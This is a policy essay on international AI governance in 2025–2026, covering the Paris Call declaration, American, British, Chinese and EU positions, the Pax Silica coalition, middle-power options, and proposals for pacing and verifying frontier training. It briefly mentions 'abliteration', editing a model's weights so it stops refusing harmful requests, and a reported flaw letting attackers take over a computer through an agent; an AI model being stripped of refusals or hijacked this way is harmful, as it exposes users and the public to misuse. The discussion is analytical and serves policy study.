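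A second set of promises concerns responsibility. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use, which would include the pre-release testing that the AI Act exempts. But a developer cannot shut down an open-weight model that someone else has downloaded. The declaration acknowledges the related danger of "abliteration", editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but does not require anyone to prevent it.

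Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but they do not promise to pass such a law.

The signatories' third commitment is to share information and set up early warnings. They want to classify incidents in the same way and exchange timely reports of serious cyberattacks and losses of control. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. They agree only to explore whether a permanent mechanism for cooperation would help.

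The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak. Its strongest clause, a commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards, refers to standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so it requires nothing of companies where no such standards exist.

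The official texts also differ on whether to include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list it. The Canadian version, which went online about an hour before the Élysée's, leaves it out and may be an earlier draft. Verification would mean checking whether signatories keep their promises, and the declaration provides no way to do that.

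### Who stayed away from Paris

The United States, Germany and the EU are missing from the list, and none appears to have publicly explained why. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the discussions. According to Stanciuc, China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

Disagreement over the declaration's content is unlikely to explain the EU's absence, because the AI Act already imposes stricter duties on model providers. Procedure may have been an obstacle, as it was with Pax Silica, although the Commission did endorse the much wider statement at the Paris summit of February 2025. Finland, France and the Netherlands signed the new declaration separately, so three EU members are now building an evaluation framework outside the institution that enforces the EU's own rules.

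Germany is harder to explain, because it signed in February 2025 and one of its leading AI companies, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, signed in November 2026. The declaration was still open to new signatories, so the German government may not have decided yet.

A country's decision not to sign can also reflect diplomacy more than policy. Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human control of advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign, but its own declaration cites what is probably the same text as part of the groundwork.

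### The American position since February 2025

The United States, China and the EU all signed the declaration of the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. That summit and the next one, in Seoul, concentrated on safety. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes how France shifted the focus to AI adoption when it hosted the Paris summit in February 2025.

About 60 countries, including China and Germany, signed the statement at the Paris AI summit, as did the EU, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). The United States and Britain declined. Reuters reported that the American government did not immediately give a reason, while Britain said it would sign only what served its national interest. A British spokesperson also said the text did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security",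 according to The Standard. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* attributes the British decision partly to a wish to align with the United States.

Vice-President Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide to American thinking at the time. He warned against excessive regulation and said that American AI must stay free of ideological bias and that foreign governments must not turn it into a tool of censorship. The summit's statement called for "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI, words the administration was removing from its own policies.

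The administration has since argued more broadly that international bodies should not govern AI centrally. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts to do so. American diplomats gave a similar reason for voting against the UN's scientific panel, saying it exceeded the organisation's mandate. But in February 2026 the United States signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

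Another reason President Trump avoids agreements that might slow development is that they would help China catch up. Yet in September 2026 his administration became more willing to discuss risks with China. Bessent was open to talking about "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Days later the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the United States kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that China had not said whether it would accept.

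That offer resembles the early-warning part of the Paris Declaration, so the United States does not seem to object to sharing warnings as such. It prefers to agree on them directly with the one other country that builds frontier models at scale. It also accepts some multilateral texts. Combs reported that six days after the Paris meeting it signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains, which it had drafted and led. The United States fairly consistently accepts joint measurement, bilateral warnings and coalitions it leads, and rejects texts that might give others a say over American developers, which the Paris Declaration's clauses on liability and national standards come close to doing.

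### Britain's compact and China's organisation

Britain has moved away from the American position. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact, under which countries would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants to negotiate it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) had already reported this plan after the Paris meeting.

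The G20 includes the United States, China, Germany and the EU, all of which are missing from the Paris list. It also works by consensus, so any of them could weaken the text or block it. Few governments would oppose a short statement that humans must stay in control of AI, so Britain might get that more easily than a duty to admit independent inspectors. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. If the talks are slow, the compact could therefore delay binding rules in Britain, which proposed it.

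In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology and experience, especially with developing countries. The proposal emphasizes access and training more than testing frontier models.

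This could appeal to governments that American chip rules have treated as smuggling risks, or that cannot afford closed American models. China can already offer them capable open-weight models. But a body based in Shanghai would struggle to persuade Western governments that it had assessed the safety of Chinese models independently, just as Chinese officials have reason to distrust a British and American assessment of Kimi K3.

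### Which commitments have changed behaviour

Direct work between testers and developers has produced the clearest results. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse after the British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses. But these tests depended on voluntary arrangements between each institute and the company, which the two governments could have made without any international declaration.

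The summits are part of the reason the institutes exist. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada created their own within about a year.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 also seems to have changed what companies publish. Sixteen developers promised to release safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had one, but Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each published their first in the days before or during that meeting. Unlike the Paris Declaration, the promise specified a document and a deadline, which is probably why it worked better than most.

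The other agreements have far fewer visible results. The Hiroshima framework has produced public answers to a common questionnaire, some of them from companies that already published similar material. No developer is known to have changed a model because of the Council of Europe convention or the UN bodies, and Moonshot is not known to have changed its release plans after the Kimi K3 assessment. The Paris Declaration is too recent to judge. The next serious incident will be a better test, because the signatories promised to exchange timely warnings.

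Cooperation on testing has given allies no say over access. Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but the American order of June 2026 cut off British users too. The Paris Declaration would not have prevented this even if the United States had signed it, because it contains no promise to consult other governments before withdrawing a model.

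## Whether cooperation strengthens or weakens a country's lead in AI

The United States treats its allies as partners against China, as customers and sometimes as competitors. The approach that best protects American leadership depends on how one defines leadership.

### Five kinds of lead

The most common measure of a lead in AI is which country has the best model. American companies have the best models, but Chinese developers are not far behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in hacking ability. The lag is probably shorter on general benchmarks. A count of notable models measures breadth instead. According to South Korean government figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the United States had 59 notable models in 2025, China had 35 and South Korea had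 eight.

The gap in computing power is much wider. According to Feith, Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Feith also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as Nvidia. Private investment in American AI was almost $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the $12.4 billion reported for China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. China has still stayed within months of the frontier, so differences in chips and investment don't predict the gap between models very well.

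CEPA writes that China now has the larger share of the global AI market, but that depends on whether one counts downloads or revenue, because a model that a million people download for free may earn its developer nothing. China's position in industrial robots is clearer, with 54% of the world's new installations in 2024 and about 2 million robots in operation.

No single country controls all the chokepoints in the AI supply chain. Jacob Helberg said at the Hudson Institute in January 2026 that Pax Silica's members had roughly 76% of the world's chipmaking capacity. The power to set rules is also divided. The EU has the most detailed law on AI models, while the United States decides who may buy the most advanced chips.

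A policy can improve one of these positions and worsen another. Helberg acknowledged that exporting technology raises a country's market share but narrows its edge in quality, because more people then have the technology. He still wants to export, with safeguards against leaks, because he thinks a country will not win the race with superb technology that nobody uses.

The effect of cooperation also depends on which country the United States wants to stay ahead of. Helping South Korea build better models reduces the American lead over South Korea, but it may not affect the lead over China, which is the one American officials usually mean. Cooperation with allies could change the lead over China in four ways, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Allied factories, electricity and money might bring the next American model forward by two months, and joint export controls might slow China by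 three. Negotiations might delay the American model by one month, and leaks might speed China up by two. An eight-month lead would then grow by 2 + 3 − 1 − 2 = 2 months, to ten. If the controls slowed China by only half a month, the lead would instead shrink by half a month. Nobody has measured all four effects together, so well-informed people can disagree about whether cooperation lengthens or shortens the lead.

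### The case that cooperation strengthens the leader

Allies have resources that the United States lacks. Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips are the familiar examples, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. American subsidies have brought some chipmaking to the United States, but TSMC plans to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan.

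This premise is sound, but it supports trade more directly than joint decisions. Nvidia buys its processors from TSMC without needing approval from an allied council. The United States needs political cooperation mainly when it wants a supplier to turn away other customers or build a factory that would otherwise be unprofitable.

Allies could also share the cost of frontier training clusters. Belfield expected these to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, perhaps too much for any one company, and pointed out that several governments could spread the debt. That argument has weakened since 2024 because American developers need allied governments' money less than Belfield expected. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, much of it on AI.

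American AI companies need allied customers. Public authorities in the EU spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction, according to Brookings, and private demand adds to that. Revenue from abroad helps pay for the next model. Wide use also gives American companies influence over standards, because other firms design their products to work with what their customers already have.

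The last premise is that allies look for other suppliers when the United States coerces them. After the June 2026 order, the Peterson Institute for International Economics published an analysis whose title warned that ad hoc American controls on AI models could help China. CEPA makes the same argument, on the grounds that nobody can suddenly ban the use of a model that customers have already downloaded. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI.

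But resentful countries do not always leave American suppliers. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, argues in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) that a country that builds on American chips, cloud platforms and models faces switching costs for decades. The EU's signing of the Pax Silica declaration while Fable 5 was still offline is consistent with this. Switching costs protect the United States best where customers have already committed. A government that has not yet chosen a supplier will see the same costs as a reason to be careful, so coercion may hurt American companies mostly by losing them future contracts. Fedasiuk also warns that treating partners as vassals would provoke a backlash.

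### The case that cooperation weakens the leader

A group of governments takes longer to decide than one. Belfield considers three ways to run a joint AI project: unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted by financial contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. All three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Belfield therefore expects the United States to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. This would speed up decisions but give allies less say in a project they were helping to fund. The F-35 fighter programme, Belfield's main model for a joint project, ran far over budget and schedule even with the United States in charge.

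Secrets may leak through partners. The usual example is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. But several Americans also spied on the project, and most frontier AI research is now done in private companies rather than guarded government laboratories. In 2024 no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, the one needed to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. An allied project under American military-grade security might leak more than a national one but less than AI companies do now. China can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training its own models on their outputs and requires no spy in an allied country.

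Partners may free-ride. Backfill is the best-known way, but governments can also join both sides' coalitions. Kazakhstan, for example, signed the Pax Silica declaration and joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members.

The State Department has considered an ultimatum to the signatories of the June statement on AI opportunity. In a draft letter that Reuters reported on in August, the department wrote that signing the declaration was a commitment, incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter. A gentler remedy is to tie benefits to contributions, as the F-35 programme did with its three tiers of partner. Those that paid more got more technology, better chances to bid for contracts and earlier deliveries.

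The remaining objection is that common rules slow only the countries that follow them. If the United States and its allies required a month of testing before each release and China did not, China could gain up to a month each time. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because developers can train the next model while officials test the last one. Rules that delay training would reduce the allies' lead more.

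Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI import the most advanced chips, which would extend the rules to outsiders. This could work on a country that wants to become an unregulated haven for data centres. It would work less well on China, which already faces American chip controls and is building its own chip supply.

On these premises, cooperation helps most with winning customers and with controlling exports of goods that several countries make. It helps least with decisions that must take effect within days and with training the next model, for which American companies already have the money and chips.

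### The American plan: lead an alliance and export to it

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump White House published in July 2025, describes competition with other countries as a race for "global dominance" but also aims to turn the American advantage into "an enduring global alliance". The government would export complete packages of chips, models, applications and standards to any country willing to join. It would also urge allies to copy American export controls, and would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs against those that sold China what American companies could not.

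Researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, annotated the plan in *Noteworthy* (2025). Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between announcing dominance and asking allies to build on American technology, since many of them already feared that the United States would use their dependence against them. Emily Kilcrease wanted more rewards for countries that align with the United States, such as faster licensing, because extraterritorial controls are the hardest kind to enforce and the easiest to evade. Janet Egan supported the complete packages because she thought American companies had focused on frontier models and neglected practical applications, which left an opening for China.

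Helberg's *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (June 2026) sets out the administration's case against national self-reliance. Helberg imagines a conference at which 40 governments each pledge a national cloud, a national model and a national champion. They spend billions copying one another in markets too small for any of them, while American companies invent the next product. Helberg calls the result "synchronized mediocrity" and proposes instead "innovation sovereignty", the ability to create something new within a trusted coalition where each member contributes what it does best.

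Helberg's main example is 5G. The United States had no national champion making radio equipment for 5G networks, so its companies bought the equipment from allies and concentrated on the cloud services and software that ran over the networks. The example supports specialisation, but the United States could choose between suppliers in friendly countries that had little power to threaten it. A European government that wants a frontier model can choose between American and Chinese developers, and the United States has already withdrawn two models.

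Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* points out that Helberg speaks for only part of the government. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has told other countries that they can have sovereign AI by buying American technology and keeping it under local control. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic implied that only the United States has sovereignty at the frontier. Neither Kratsios nor Helberg explains what would stop a future government from cutting off a partner. The essay proposes assurances strong enough to survive elections, with an exception for countries that become adversaries. That exception is reasonable, but somebody has to decide when it applies, and partners will assume the United States would decide alone.

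### Building frontier AI together

Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies go beyond cooperating on exports and supply chains and train frontier models together. Belfield ranks three possible owners of the most advanced AI (an allied project, a national project and private companies) on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile races and resistance to misuse. The national project comes first on security, and private companies come first on feasibility, where the allied project comes last. The rankings are Belfield's judgements rather than measurements.

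The project would start with a pilot, in which governments would commit in advance to buy the next generation of AI chips and use them to train a single model. Customers would already have ordered the current generation. If the pilot worked, governments would build larger clusters and gradually bring in the remaining private and national projects. Members could use the model through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country could run copies under inspection, much as nuclear power stations receive enriched uranium from a central plant.

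Belfield's most original argument is that a joint project would make peace more likely. A rival that expects to lose the AI race can accept American supremacy, negotiate, or threaten force. Belfield thinks it would have less reason to threaten force against a joint project, because an American president could not easily prepare a surprise attack without the allies noticing. The project would also produce records of its training runs and safety tests, some of which its members could show to China.

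The design does less to protect the allies from the United States. The data centres would be on American soil, under American security agencies, and the American government would make the final decisions. Members could leave, but they could not take the computers. Belfield thinks the allies would have some leverage because they could threaten to build a rival project, but concedes that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence and would find that threat hard to carry out.

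### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to cooperate so they can stay ahead of autocracies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his plan as a coalition that shares supply chains, keeps adversaries out of them and tightens controls on chips. Amodei puts AI in the same category as nuclear weapons and compares a country without it to medieval swordsmen facing marines.

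Anthropic similarly argues that democracies have a large lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of frontier models, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because Chinese developers compete with it, but it also gave up sales in September 2025 when it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are located.

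Critics doubt that export controls can remain effective. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot use them to stop frontier AI from spreading and should concentrate on regulating it at home. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on access to running models. The two sides disagree less than it appears, because controls can make computing power scarcer in China, as Feith's figures suggest, without stopping Chinese models from staying close to the frontier.

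A coalition made up only of democracies could control lithography and advanced fabrication, because the main chipmaking economies among America's allies are democracies. But Pax Silica also includes Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, because the United States wants their capital or minerals. Including them gives the coalition some of the capital and minerals it would otherwise lack, but weakens its claim to be defending democracy.

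### Alliances that rest on mutual dependence

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the older alliance of shared values was failing anyway. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, published soon after the coalition's launch, he welcomes an arrangement in which allies supply things the United States needs and get advanced AI in return. This bargain would be less generous than the old alliance but more likely to last, because it would serve American interests whoever was president. Under it, Germany would make industrial components, which it already does well, rather than build frontier models.

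Leicht sees several ways the bargain could fail. First, the United States could use technology agreements to win unrelated disputes. In December 2025 it reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain while seeking concessions on trade and other matters. Second, public opinion could become an obstacle, because a deal that affects 20% of an economy will attract much more attention than one that affects 1%. Third, the United States wants to bring home the industries that give allies their leverage. If ASML taught American companies to make EUV machines, the Netherlands would lose what it has to offer in the bargain.

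American officials can have a model switched off within hours, while a halt to deliveries of Dutch chipmaking machines would take months to affect American chip supplies. Dependence that looks mutual over a decade can therefore be one-sided in a crisis, when the country that controls a service has an advantage over the country that controls equipment. This gives allies a reason to want models they can run themselves.

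### What the EU and other middle powers can do

For countries without their own frontier developers, the question is how to avoid falling under the leader's control. In theory, they can join the American side, join a Chinese bloc or stay out of both (*Brokerage in the Black Box*, 2026), but economic ties to both powers make it hard to stay out. Most of the debate in Europe is about three narrower strategies: aligning with the United States, pooling resources with other middle powers, and keeping open-weight models in reserve.

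Aligning with one superpower gives a country the quickest access to the best models and chips, but Chatham House calls it a bet that the superpower will remain willing and able to supply them. It advises governments to write down what each side owes the other and when either may suspend the arrangement, and to keep enough experts at home to evaluate foreign systems. They could also trade energy, location or market access for investment in data centres. The EU has followed little of this advice so far, since neither its joint statement of August 2025 nor the Pax Silica declaration guarantees it access.

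Pooling resources would give middle powers more control but cost much more. After the June order, Leicht estimated that an independent frontier laboratory would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. He told Reed that middle powers should build their own frontier models, though he had earlier described such moonshots in *Forging a Pax Silica* as expensive, speculative and dangerous.

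The cost of $125 billion a year is large but not impossible. It would equal a little over 5% of what EU public authorities already spend on purchases. But it would also be less than a fifth of what five American companies will probably invest in 2026 alone, so the money would not guarantee a frontier model. The coalition would also have to stay united under American pressure. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj worries that setting the bar this high will persuade governments to do nothing.

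*Middle power AI agency*, from Brookings, recommends a smaller arrangement called "modular sovereignty". It builds on an earlier Brookings report (2026), which concluded that almost no country could build every layer of AI itself and described sovereignty as a spectrum of choices. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where American platforms are less established. China is already strong in these fields and often cheaper, so the group would compete for customers who care more about who controls a system than about its price.

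Participating governments would provide the market by committing a fixed share of their spending in certain categories to suppliers from the group and opening their tenders to one another. A Japanese robot maker could then borrow against a guaranteed order from a German hospital network. This would avoid a new EU tax or common debt, which all member states would have to approve. However, World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so governments would have to rely on security exceptions.

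Brookings compares two European precedents. Airbus succeeded with a company responsible for delivery, its own capital and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a project for a shared European cloud, had a standards association and many pilot projects, but it had little capital and no single organisation had to deliver a product. These differences seem to matter, though Airbus also needed decades of government support.

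The first joint project could build on Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and industry. Such a project would bring only limited independence, since Noetra's planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings admits that the whole effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funding instruments can provide only tens of billions. The United States might also respond with tariffs or licence conditions on chips. The draft State Department letter could be a warning of this, since "duplicative initiatives" might include a project that allies run without the United States.

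Middle powers would give up the least by keeping a Chinese open-weight model as a fallback. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes using China as leverage as well as insurance. It argues that middle powers should demand access to American frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and turn to China if the United States refuses. The threat might work for a country that supplies chips, but carrying it out would be very harmful for Europe, Japan or South Korea, which would exchange dependence on an ally for dependence on a rival.

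The EU can use different strategies for different needs. For now, it can get frontier models only from abroad, so it has to bargain for access. It can pool purchasing with Japan and South Korea for critical systems, where last year's capability is often good enough. It can store open-weight models immediately, without anyone's agreement. *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty* (Ballesteros, Laux and Berild Lundblad, 2026) defines technological sovereignty as the ability to make meaningful choices without being locked in. A mixed strategy comes closer to that than either self-sufficiency or simple alignment.

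### Whether leading the race is the right aim

All these strategies assume that a lead is worth having, but critics argue that racing for one raises risks for everyone, including the leader. Countries that fear losing have a reason to shorten safety tests and release models early, and a dangerous model can do harm far beyond the country that built it. Secrecy makes this worse. Belfield recalls that the United States built up its arsenal during the Cold War in response to a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that secrecy had helped to exaggerate.

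Some critics doubt that there is a single race. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes an arms race, which rewards secrecy and denying rivals access to technology, from an innovation race with many winners and a platform race that depends on how many people adopt a technology. It argues that the United States invests mainly in the arms race and China increasingly in the other two. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the export controls of October 2022 partly to a few officials with shared backgrounds in think tanks and research on existential risk. This history helps explain how the race became American policy, but it doesn't show whether the policy is wrong.

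The standard reply is that restraint without verification favours whoever cheats. If a country with an eight-month lead stops training for six months and its rival carries on, the lead shrinks to two months. The pause also makes the world no safer, because the rival will soon build the same model. Defenders of the lead add that a developer far ahead can spend an extra month on testing without being overtaken, while one in a close race may feel that it cannot.

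Both sides can accept a short delay that doesn't use up the lead. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. In November, Amodei proposed a version of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor, and governments would be able to block risky training. He still opposes a general pause. His position is consistent with his support for chip controls, since a larger lead over China would allow a longer wait. But waiting helps only if the leader uses the time for safety, and the company that waits may lose ground to American competitors before it loses any to China.

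Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement between the two rivals, the United States and China. They would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and bans dangerous research until AI development can continue safely. People would keep access to today's AI applications. Verification is central to the plan because the two governments do not trust each other.

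Large training runs are easier to verify than most software because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Belfield describes how governments could register every advanced chip and inspect data centres, and how an auditor could send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would not need to see what the chip was computing. Better algorithms would weaken all these methods because they let a developer build the same model with fewer chips.

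The two governments would also have to agree on what they were trying to prevent. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks, reports that Chinese officials and companies still associate AI safety mainly with existing problems, such as content rules and American chip restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* presents the official dialogue as a way for both countries to de-escalate. The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures before either side commits to a limit.

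Export controls help preserve the lead that gives the United States room for a short delay. But they also encourage China to make its own chips, which would be much harder for foreign inspectors to count than chips from Nvidia and TSMC.
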